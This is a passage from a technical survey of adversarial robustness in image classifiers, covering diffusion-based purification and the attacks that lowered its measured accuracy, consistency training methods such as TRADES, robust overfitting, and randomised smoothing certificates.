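The two defences that did not rely on the effect were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and a variant of it. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust. Quilting may be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how the defence picks its patches.

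Combining transformations does not obviously help. Athalye and colleagues cite earlier work by He and colleagues, which found that combined defences are usually not much stronger than their strongest member. Later proposals used much larger mixtures. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes one that includes reduced colour precision, JPEG noise, swirls, zooms, contrast changes and denoising. The attacker can also average over draws from such a mixture, but a wider range of transformations makes each gradient estimate noisier, so the attack needs more draws per step. An attack may therefore fail only because the attacker used too few draws.

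### DiffPure

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN were early examples of adversarial purification, which uses a generative model to turn a suspect image into a clean one. Researchers returned to the idea when diffusion models greatly improved image generation. A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to its training images. It can then generate an image from pure noise by removing a little at a time.

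Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the method DiffPure, which uses an existing diffusion model in four steps:

1. Choose how much noise to add, expressed as a time t* between 0 (none) and 1 (pure noise). On CIFAR-10 the usual choice is 100 noise steps out of the 1,000 used for generating images.
2. Scale the suspect image x down slightly and add random noise z: x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z, where α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows.
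3. Run the diffusion model from t* back to 0. Each step removes some of the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

With α = 0.9, for example, the image keeps 95% of its contrast and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, an attack budget of 8/255 amounts to 0.063, so the noise is about five times as large as the attacker's change. The noise has to be strong enough to drown out the attack but weak enough to leave the outline of the object, from which the model fills in plausible detail.

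Two theorems support the design, though neither shows that it works. The first states that adding noise steadily reduces the KL divergence between the distributions of attacked and clean images. This does not guarantee that any particular image gets its correct label back. The second states that the distance between the purified image and the original is at most the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with t*. This bound is smallest when there is no purification. It limits the damage that purification can do, but does not show that the purified image is any closer to the original than the attacked image was.

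Testing DiffPure properly is difficult because the usual way of computing a gradient stores every intermediate result, so the memory needed grows with the number of denoising steps. Nie and colleagues avoided this by solving a second equation that recovers the gradient with constant memory, although the gradient is only as accurate as the numerical solution. In their tests with AutoAttack, DiffPure beat the best adversarial training by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet. Its advantage reached 36 points on attacks the adversarially trained models had not been trained against.

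### From 71% to 46%

Later attacks lowered DiffPure's measured robust accuracy. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 71.29% in DiffPure's original evaluation, 51.13% under the procedure from Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), and 45.83% under Li and colleagues' own attack. Accuracy on unaltered images was about 90% throughout.

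Li and colleagues ran their attack three times on 512 randomly chosen test images. With a sample of that size, chance can easily move a result by two percentage points, so the difference between the last two figures is somewhat uncertain, but the fall from 71% is too large to be explained by chance. The final figure happens to match the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network under PGD, though the two attacks are not equivalent.

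The stronger attack used only known techniques, combining PGD with exact gradients, 200 steps, and an average over 20 noise draws at each step. Each image required 4,000 passes through the purifier, each with 100 denoising steps, or 400,000 forward runs of the diffusion model and as many backward runs. Doubling the draws to 40 gave an accuracy of 45.64%, and doubling the steps to 400 gave 46.16%, so this attack had probably reached its limit. The identity stand-in was the weakest attack, leaving accuracy at 81.40%.

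*DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons why earlier automatic attacks failed on diffusion purifiers: vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. Athalye and colleagues had listed the gradient problems and randomness five years earlier, and memory use is only a hardware limitation. They also argued that a defence is not more robust because attacking it takes longer. If finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on an otherwise equal defence, the two are equally robust. Slower attacks may still deter some attackers, but robust accuracy is not meant to measure attack time.

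Li and colleagues also proposed an improvement to DiffPure, whose denoiser is trained only to recover clean images from noisy copies. Because traces of an attack remain after DiffPure adds noise, they fine-tuned the diffusion model on attacked images so that it learned to remove the noise and the attack together. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 4.4 percentage points over DiffPure, with similar accuracy on clean images.

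### Randomness and compression

DiffPure's remaining robustness could come from removing the attack or from making the attack hard to compute. Two groups tested this by varying the randomness and reached opposite conclusions.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, varied how much fresh noise the model adds at each denoising step, from none (a scheme known as DDIM) to entirely new noise every time. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with averaging rose continuously as the share of fresh noise increased. Zhang and colleagues concluded that randomness makes purification more robust, and built a defence on the noisiest setting. But more randomness also worsens the attacker's gradient estimates. That alone would raise the measured accuracy, and their test cannot distinguish this effect from a real gain in robustness.

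Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, fixed the random numbers so that the purifier made identical choices during the attack and the test. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. On ImageNet at 4/255, under the stand-in attack, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. They attribute most of the reported gain to gradient masking and the rest to the purifier itself.

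The estimated effect of randomness depends on the attack used. The 71.9% comes from an attack without averaging. With averaging, Liu and Wei measured 59.3%, and Li and colleagues' more thorough attack reached 45.83%. Using 45.83% instead of 71.9% lowers the estimated contribution of randomness from 48 percentage points to about 22, although the two studies did not use identical set-ups.

Liu and Wei argue that averaging only partly overcomes the randomness of a purifier this random, because an averaged attack targets the system's typical behaviour, while the purifier processes the image using one particular draw. They measured the cosine similarity between attack directions, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.08 between attacks computed for two different draws, and only 0.17 between an averaged attack and the best attack for a given draw.

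The 23.7% figure shows that for most images and a given draw of noise, an adversarial example exists within the budget. It does not estimate the accuracy DiffPure would keep in use, because an attacker outside the laboratory cannot normally fix the defender's random numbers. The protection comes from the attacker not knowing the draw, and repeated attempts weaken it. If an altered image fools the system on 30% of draws, at least one of ten submissions will succeed 97% of the time.

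The protection that remains when the random numbers are fixed has a different explanation from the one in the DiffPure paper. Purification moves an attacked image further from the original, not back towards it. On CIFAR-10, it increased the average l2 distance from the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64, and a standard measure of visual similarity also got worse. With the random numbers fixed, however, purification brings different versions of the same image closer together. Small changes that had spread over a radius of 1.00 around an image covered a radius of 0.24 afterwards, and this smaller region is less likely to cross a boundary between classes.

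Liu and Wei measure the shrinkage with a compression rate:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ / ‖δ‖, averaged over small random changes δ

This rate is close to the Lipschitz constant, except that it takes an average where the Lipschitz constant takes the worst case. It predicted robustness well. With 10 noise steps, the rate was 0.55 and accuracy under fixed randomness was 0.1%. With 50 steps the figures were 0.30 and 8.6%, with 100 steps 0.23 and 23.7%, and with 150 steps 0.20 and 35.3%. Purifiers with other sampling schemes fell on the same curve. Purification's real contribution is therefore a form of smoothing, but Li and colleagues found that accuracy on clean images falls steadily as the noise increases. Purification mostly compresses changes that make an image look unnatural, and largely lets through changes that resemble natural variation between images.

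The denoising schedule can be much shorter than DiffPure's. With the DDIM scheme, Li and colleagues measured 41.21% robust accuracy with 100 denoising steps and 41.41% with one, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.50% to 91.80%. Under that scheme, most of the denoising steps that made DiffPure slow to run and computationally demanding to attack added very little robustness.

### Realistic reconstructions

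Shin and Song showed in 2017 that an attacker can also bypass ordinary JPEG compression by using a differentiable version of it. In *Keep It Real* (2025), Räber, Aczel and colleagues tested JPEG and newer compressors based on neural networks on ImageNet, using attacks of up to 400 PGD steps. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy with JPEG was 0.26%, compared with 71.02% on unaltered images.

One neural compressor, Hyperprior, appeared almost immune, with 78.92% accuracy under the same attack. Räber and colleagues then replaced its gradients with random numbers and got 79.22%, so the true gradients had helped the attack no more than noise did. When they attacked through a second network trained to imitate the compressor, accuracy fell to 0.98%. Hyperprior's apparent robustness was therefore due to gradient masking, although it was designed only to compress images.

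Compressors that produce realistic images were harder to break. A conventional compressor minimises the difference from the original, and its output often looks blurred. A realistic one also generates plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, so that its outputs as a group resemble natural photographs. Räber and colleagues tested CRDR, a compressor with an adjustable realism setting. At 4/255, accuracy was 19.22% with high realism and 7.68% with low realism.

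Part of that difference comes from accuracy on unaltered images, where the realistic version also did better, at 62.02% against 46.14%. But it also kept about twice as large a share of its clean accuracy under attack, 31% against 17%. Räber and colleagues suggest this is because realistic images are closer to what the classifier saw in training, and because the invented detail may cover up the attacker's changes. They also measured how rough the loss surface was, since a rough surface misleads gradient attacks. The realistic version's surface was slightly smoother than the other's, so gradient masking does not explain its advantage. Both surfaces were about six times as rough as the bare classifier's, however, so some masking probably remains in both.

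The protection is modest. At an attack budget of 8/255, the realistic version's accuracy was 24.36% after 10 attack steps, 7.46% after 200 and 6.46% after 400, so it was still falling slowly when the test ended. Räber and colleagues also put the compressor in front of eleven of the most robust published classifiers, and it lowered the accuracy of every one.

CRDR's speed is a more practical advantage. It purified 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while Lee and Kim's diffusion method took more than an hour. Attacking a faster defence also takes less compute, which makes its robust accuracy easier to measure.

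### One attack against many purifiers

If purifiers all work by smoothing away the same sort of detail, they may also fail to remove the same changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by building attacks on one purifier and applying them unchanged to eight others. The eight were two blurring filters, JPEG, DiffPure and four newer diffusion methods. The attacks were built on a small diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, using 40 PGD steps with five noise draws each. The test used 500 ImageNet-style images at a budget of 4/255, half the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

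The attack succeeded on 58.0% to 96.2% of images across the eight purifiers, averaging 79.5%. Against DiffPure it succeeded on 63.6%, compared with 6.0% for PGD aimed at the classifier alone. Each attack took 2.3 minutes per image and used no gradients from the target purifier and no queries to it. An attacker can therefore avoid much of the computation needed to attack a slow purifier by attacking a fast one.

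An attack's success depends on which substitute it uses. Attacks built on a simple blurring filter worked on other filters but succeeded on only 7.4% of images against DiffPure, because they relied on changes that a diffusion model removes. The identity substitute also did poorly against DiffPure, at 15.8%. It assumes that g(x) is close to x, but Wang and colleagues found that diffusion purifiers alter even unattacked images considerably. They also found that purifiers mostly smooth the attacked regions into a consistent output and, in line with Liu and Wei's distance measurements, rarely restore the original image.

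These results also weaken the case for switching at random between several purifiers, since one altered image can defeat most of them. But the attacker in this experiment had the exact classifier and lacked only the purifier. In Wang and colleagues' tests on undefended classifiers at the same budget, PGD examples made on one network fooled three others only 2.8% of the time on average.

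## 2018 to 2026: training image classifiers to agree on clean and perturbed inputs

A purifier protects a classifier partly by bringing different versions of an image closer together before classification. Consistency training builds that effect into the classifier by adding a loss term that penalises differences between its outputs for an image and for an altered version of it. Methods differ mainly in whether an attack or a random process produces the altered version.

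### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added such a term to adversarial training. For each image x and its adversarial version x′, they penalised the squared distance between the two lists of logits:

λ · ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

where z stands for the logits and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On ImageNet they reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box PGD with a budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

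Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) refuted the claim within months by attacking the defence under the same rules but with many more PGD steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.6%. They found that the network's loss surface was bumpy, so a short search tended to stall before it reached the adversarial examples. A pairing term can encourage this bumpiness because it penalises disagreement only on the examples that the training attack finds. The network can therefore lower the penalty either by giving consistent outputs throughout the perturbation budget or by making the remaining adversarial examples harder to find.

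### TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived an agreement term from a split of the error rate:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that a change within the budget can push across a nearby boundary between classes. The paper's CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 15% of unaltered images, and AutoAttack later made it misclassify another 32%, leaving a robust accuracy of about 53%. The paper had reported about 56%, so most of this gain remained under the stronger test, unlike the gain from logit pairing.

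The training method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

minimise the average of [ CE(f(x), y) + β · maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ]

CE is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The KL term is close to the smoothness term of virtual adversarial training, but it uses multi-step PGD to search for the worst δ. The weight β controls the tradeoff between accuracy on unaltered images and agreement between predictions on clean and perturbed inputs.

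Suppose there are two classes and the first is correct. The network's prediction is (0.7, 0.3) on the clean image and (0.4, 0.6) on the perturbed one. The KL term is 0.7 · log(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.6) = 0.184, and the clean cross-entropy is −log 0.7 = 0.357. At β = 6, a common setting, the KL term contributes 1.10 to the loss, about three times as much as the cross-entropy.

A less confident network might predict (0.6, 0.4) on the clean image and (0.5, 0.5) on the perturbed one. Its cross-entropy is higher, at 0.511, but its KL term is only 0.020. At β = 6 its total loss is 0.63, compared with 1.46 for the previous network, so training strongly pushes towards the less confident predictions. At β = 1 the totals are 0.53 and 0.54, so training hardly pushes towards either.

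In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 three times with TRADES and three times with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. TRADES had higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack (47.62% against 46.74%) but lower accuracy on unaltered images (79.67% against 82.92%). Wang and colleagues also note that the agreement term pulls the predictions for the clean and perturbed images together even when the clean prediction is wrong. If the network is equally confident in the wrong class on both images, the KL term is zero.

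### Agreement without labels

The KL term compares only two predictions, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. It is not enough on its own, because it is zero for a network that gives every image the same probabilities. The network learns the classes from the labelled images and uses the unlabelled ones to learn where its predictions should stay constant.

Theory gives a reason to expect this to help. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied two classes of points in d dimensions, each scattered in a bell curve around its own centre. One labelled point can be enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% ordinary error. To learn a classifier that is robust to an l-infinity attack of size ε, any method needs a number of points that grows at least as fast as ε²√d / log d. Uesato and colleagues proved that the extra points can be unlabelled, and that a number proportional to ε²√d is enough.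 The proof depends on this simple arrangement of classes, which real images do not follow.

Experiments in 2019 showed that unlabelled images can improve robustness. Uesato and colleagues' strongest variants trained the network on its own guessed labels as well as for agreement between clean and perturbed inputs. They raised robust accuracy by up to 21.7 percentage points, over 95% of the gain that the same number of extra labelled images would have given. Carmon and colleagues kept all 50,000 labels and added 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images. Their network, trained robustly with guessed labels for the added images, beat the best earlier robust accuracy by more than five percentage points.

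That result is limited because the extra images matched the test set unusually well. CIFAR-10 was itself selected from 80 Million Tiny Images, and Carmon and colleagues picked the images there that most resembled it. The gain also came mainly from guessed labels and more images, not from an agreement term.

### Random changes and worst-case changes

Other researchers used the same kind of loss with random alterations. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, applied strong random changes of colour and shape to unlabelled images and trained the network to keep its original prediction. For text, they translated each passage into another language and back. They aimed to train with fewer labels, and with only 250 labelled images their network's error on CIFAR-10 was 5.43%.

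Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) aimed at corruptions such as fog, blur and sensor noise in *AugMix*. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the image through several short chains of random operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colours.
2. Blend the results in random proportions, then blend the mixture with the original image.
3. Repeat this to get a second altered version.
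4. Penalise disagreement among the predictions for the original and the two altered versions.

AugMix's penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence from each prediction to the mean prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlapped with the test corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with many kinds of corruption at five strengths, AugMix lowered a Wide ResNet's average error from 26.9% to 11.2%.

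That result is little evidence of robustness to attacks, because fog and noise do not depend on the network's weights. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses changes whose effects add up. A network trained to give the same answer on randomly altered inputs can therefore remain vulnerable to changes in the few harmful directions.

Training a classifier to make matching predictions on two versions of an image can lower its accuracy under attack. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, trained four networks on attacked CIFAR-10 images with the same random augmentations. The network trained without an agreement term was 85.41% accurate on unaltered images and 55.18% accurate under 100 steps of PGD. Adding a term that matched predictions on two unattacked augmentations of each image raised clean accuracy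 to 88.01% but lowered accuracy under attack to 53.11%. When only one of the two augmentations was attacked, accuracy under attack was 53.20%. It rose above the original 55.18%, to 56.38%, only when both were attacked.

Adversarial training also makes classifiers slightly more accurate on corrupted images. In the same study, adversarial training alone lowered the average error on these images from 27.0% to 24.0%, a much smaller reduction than AugMix achieved with a different network.

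### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training, usually soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and then declines while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting, a problem that ordinary training largely avoids.

With standard adversarial training, Tack and colleagues measured 47.63% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best point in training and 40.43% after the last of 200 epochs, or passes through the data. Clean accuracy rose from 83.43% to 84.57% over the same period, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the decline. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, found that by the end of training, a similar network's accuracy under attack was 42 percentage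 points higher on training images than on test images.

The cause is still disputed. One explanation is that the network memorises the hard label of every attacked training image, including ambiguous ones for which a confident answer is misleading. An agreement term might help because its target is a graded prediction rather than a hard label.

The simple remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from its best epoch. This requires little more than a set of held-out images to identify that epoch. A new method should therefore beat the best epoch of ordinary adversarial training, not the last one.

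### Matching two attacked versions

Tack and colleagues apply two random augmentations to each image, attack each result separately, and penalise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions on the two attacked versions. They add this penalty to the average of the two versions' adversarial training losses. They reason that the direction in which an attack pushes an image carries information about the image, so two views of one cat should both be easiest to mistake for the same wrong class, such as dog. In 77% of successful attacks, the network predicted the class it had ranked highest among the wrong ones for the clean image.

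Adversarially trained networks tend to be unconfident, which makes differences between their predictions look small. The method therefore divides the logits by 0.5 before comparing the predictions. With two classes, for example, predictions of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) become (0.84, 0.16) and (0.31, 0.69), and the divergence between them rises from 0.046 to 0.157.

After the last epoch, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.57%, compared with 40.43% for standard adversarial training. At each method's best epoch, the figures were 49.05% and 47.63%. Most of the eight-point gain after the last epoch therefore comes from reduced overfitting, much of which early stopping also prevents.

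Most of the remaining gain came from richer data augmentation rather than the agreement term. The standard network was trained with only random crops and flips, while the new method also used AutoAugment, a learned set of augmentations. Under 100 steps of PGD, the richer augmentation alone raised last-epoch accuracy from 44.86% to 55.18%, and the agreement term added only 1.2 points. A rival method that perturbs the network's weights during training had slightly higher last-epoch accuracy than the new method under AutoAttack, at 49.60%, but its clean accuracy was six points lower.

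The term also adds little to TRADES, which already rewards agreement. At the best epoch, adding it changed TRADES's robust accuracy from 49.32% to 49.01% on a small network and from 53.02% to 53.11% on a larger one.

### Agreeing with an averaged teacher

Zhang and colleagues compare two networks instead of two augmentations. A student network trains on attacked images. The final model is a teacher network of the same design, whose weights are a running average of the student's. After each training step, each teacher weight becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the student's, so the teacher reflects roughly the last thousand steps. The loss penalises the squared difference between the student's prediction on the attacked image and the teacher's prediction on the clean one.

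Introducing the agreement term later in training works better, because an untrained teacher gives poor targets. When the term began in the first epoch, robust accuracy was 49.63% and clean accuracy was 79.46%. Starting it at epoch 100, after the first cut in the learning rate, raised these to 50.75% and 83.56%. Standard adversarial training reached 46.96% and 83.62%. The gap between training and test accuracy under attack shrank from 42 points to 17.

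Averaging the weights accounts for part of this. Adversarial training with weight averaging but no agreement term reached 49.89% on a closely related network, according to figures collected by Wang and colleagues. The two studies are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the agreement term adds about one percentage point. For overfitting, however, Zhang and colleagues found that the agreement term explained almost all of the reduction in the gap between training and test accuracy, and that averaging had little effect.

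### Robust Alignment and margin supervision

By 2026 the focus had shifted from overfitting to the loss of clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues studied "boundary samples", images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly changed robust accuracy, and weakening it moderately improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

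Robust Alignment therefore uses weaker attacks on boundary samples. It also changes which predictions have to match. Training makes two augmented versions of an image, attacks both, and blends the results. The prediction for this blend should equal the same blend of the predictions for the unattacked versions. If those are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), an equal blend should produce (0.7, 0.3). Like manifold mixup, this encourages the output to change gradually between two points, but here an attack produces the points. A theorem shows that this training term penalises curvature in the network's response, but only in the limit where the perturbation budget shrinks to zero.

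The table gives AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In each cell, the number before the arrow is for standard adversarial training in the same study.

| Method and tester | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched attacks, Tack and colleagues, last epoch | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 84.57% → 86.45% | 40.43% → 48.57% |
| Matched attacks, Tack and colleagues, best epoch | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 83.43% → 85.25% | 47.63% → 49.05% |
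| Matched attacks, Zhang and colleagues, best epoch | ResNet-18 | 83.62% → 84.73% | 46.96% → 49.16% |
| Matched attacks, Wang and colleagues, best epoch | ResNet-18 | 82.92% → 83.42% | 46.74% → 47.72% |
| Matched attacks, Wang and colleagues, best epoch | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% → 86.90% | 50.96% → 50.83% |
| Averaged teacher, Zhang and colleagues, best epoch | ResNet-18 | 83.62% → 83.56% | 46.96% → 50.75% |
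| Robust Alignment, Wang and colleagues, best epoch | ResNet-18 | 82.92% → 83.69% | 46.74% → 47.94% |
| Robust Alignment, Wang and colleagues, best epoch | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% → 87.54% | 50.96% → 51.76% |

Robust Alignment raises robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy, as intended, but the gains are small. Its lead over matched attacks on ResNet-18 is 0.22 points, about the same as the spread between training runs. On the larger network, matched attacks had no benefit at the best epoch. When Wang and colleagues added their ideas to a stronger recipe that includes weight averaging, robust accuracy rose from 50.72% to 51.65%.

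*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) returned to random alterations. One term in the loss penalises any image on which the correct class's logit leads the runner-up by less than 1. A second penalises the KL divergence between predictions on the clean image and on a copy with mild noise or blur. The reasoning follows the margin bound, in which the ratio of lead to sensitivity matters. On CIFAR-100, the average lead rose from 2.31 to 3.64 and measured sensitivity fell from 4.87 to 3.52, so the ratio more than doubled.

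This does not make the network robust to attacks. The sensitivity figure is an average over random noise, but the bound depends on the worst case, and Khazem tested only corruptions. Even on corruptions, the size of the gain is unclear. Average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rises from 39.92% to 43.48% in one table, but from 42.4% to 43.1% in another for the same type of network. AugMix scores higher in the second table, at 44.1%. All these figures are far below the 88.8% implied by AugMix's original error rate, so the comparison probably understated what AugMix can do.

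### The record and what it costs

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. As of July 2026, the top model for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255 had 75.28% robust and 93.60% clean accuracy. The top model for ImageNet at a limit of 4/255 had 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. The robust accuracies are upper bounds, since a stronger attack could lower them. Both models date from 2024, as do the newest models on the leaderboard.

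The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet, 5.9 and 12.2 points above the two robust record holders. This comparison overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because CoCa, the ordinary ImageNet leader, also learned from a vast extra collection of captioned images. It is fairer to compare each robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture. The robust models were then less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, for the 41 models with an exact match, and 8.5 points on ImageNet. These averages are still approximate, because the reference accuracies come from published papers and model collections with different training recipes.

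Clean accuracy has risen along with robustness. The average robust ImageNet model had 62.56% clean accuracy in 2019 and 77.35% in 2024.

Consistency training contributed little to the rise to 75%. With early stopping, the agreement methods add zero to four points to standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and part of that gain comes from augmentation or weight averaging. Extra training data made a much larger difference. Wang and colleagues measured 51.88% robust accuracy for TRADES on WideResNet-28-10, using only CIFAR-10's own training images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 67.31% with the same loss and nearly the same network by training for longer on 20 million images from a diffusion model. A larger network and 50 million generated images raised this to 70.69%.

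The current record started from a still larger network that scored 73.71%. MeanSparse, applied after training, then added 1.6 points by suppressing small deviations of inner features from their average, a form of representation smoothing. The 2023 recipe always included TRADES's agreement term. None of these comparisons tests networks of that size without it, so its contribution there could be larger or smaller than the few points measured on small networks.

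## 2019 to 2026: averaging predictions or features over random noise

A network that gives the same answer on noisy copies of an image can still be fooled by an attack designed against it. Randomised smoothing changes how the system predicts so that this agreement can be used to prove a prediction robust. It adds fresh random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calculates how much an attacker must alter the image before the winning class can change.

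The smoothed classifier g is built on an ordinary one, the base classifier f:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise η is Gaussian, meaning that each input value independently receives a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used averaging over noise to train the first ImageNet classifier with a proof of robustness, but their guarantee was looser than necessary.

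### The certificate

Suppose that class A wins a share pA of the votes over all possible noise, and that the runner-up wins pB. Let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The prediction cannot change within the l2 radius

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ]

With σ = 0.5, pA = 80% and pB = 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28) = 0.53.

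The proof rests on how little the noise changes when the image moves. An attack of l2 length d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, and if d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Take two classes, and consider every base classifier that gives A a share pA of the old cloud. The worst of them gives A exactly those points whose probability falls most when the cloud moves. These points fill one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, and A's share of the new cloud is then

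Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ )

A's share stays above one half as long as the attack's length d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). With pA = 90% and σ = 0.5, an attack of length 0.5 can lower A's share to 61% at worst, and an attack needs a length of at least 0.64 to lower it to 50%.

The formula is also a case of the Lipschitz margin bound. After smoothing, Φ⁻¹ of each class's vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier, so the bound m/(2L) gives the same radius. This limit on the Lipschitz constant does not depend on the network's depth, and calculating it does not require multiplying spectral norms.

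### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate A.
2. Classify a fresh set of n copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for A. Reusing the first set would favour whichever class had been lucky in it.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on pA from the count, with an error rate α of 0.001.
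4. If the bound is above one half, return A with the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). This takes pB to be everything that is left over, the worst case. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose that σ is 0.5 and all 1,000 copies vote for A. If the true share were p, the chance of a unanimous vote would be p¹⁰⁰⁰, which is below 0.001 for any p under 0.9931. The lower bound on p is therefore 0.9931, and the radius is 0.5 × 2.46 = 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the bound rises to 0.99993 and the radius to 1.91, so using a hundred times as many copies increases the radius by only 55%. A base classifier that always answered A could never be fooled, but 100,000 copies would still give it a radius of only 1.91.

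This certificate is statistical, unlike that of a 1-Lipschitz network, and there is a chance of up to 0.1% that the stated radius is too large. The attacker may know the network, σ and the whole procedure, but the system must draw its noise independently of the attacked image.

Some systems discard noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure and count only the rest, which can invalidate the proof. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the usual formula can give a false radius when it uses the winning class's share of the remaining votes. In their simplest example, the input is the number −0.1 and σ is 1. The system keeps only noisy values below −1, which count as votes for one class, or above 1, which count as votes for the other. The first class wins 57.6% of the remaining votes, for which the formula gives a radius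 of 0.19, but the decision flips at zero, only 0.1 away. The radius is wrong because the share of discarded copies also changes as the input moves. Including discarded copies in the total gives shares of 18.4% and 13.6%, which produce the correct radius of 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found verified label changes inside the false radii of a published defence that filters its votes.

### The cost of noise

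A larger σ allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. The base classifier has to train on noisy images, because they look very different from ordinary training images, and even then its accuracy falls. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues were 67% accurate on unaltered images with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius, was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. An l2 change of 1 is enough to alter 100 pixel values by 25 steps each, out of 255.

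Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Predicting a class without certifying a radius requires far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also cause abstentions within the certified radius by moving the image to a point where the vote is nearly even.

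The guarantee is weak against an attacker who can alter every pixel. If each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values changes by the same amount, the l2 length of the change is about 55 (√3,072) times that amount. The radius of 1.23 in the example therefore guarantees robustness to changes of only about 5.7/255 per value. The usual l-infinity budget of 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74, which takes about 27,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.5. On a 224-by-224 ImageNet photograph, a radius of 0.5 covers only 0.33/255 per value, which is less than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1.

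No proof that uses only the same vote shares can close this gap. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same shares has a smoothed prediction that flips. The largest region these shares can certify is therefore the l2 ball of radius R, and any l-infinity budget above R/√3,072 includes changes outside it. A better guarantee would need more information about the classifier or a different kind of noise. For example, Laplace noise gives guarantees for the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes.

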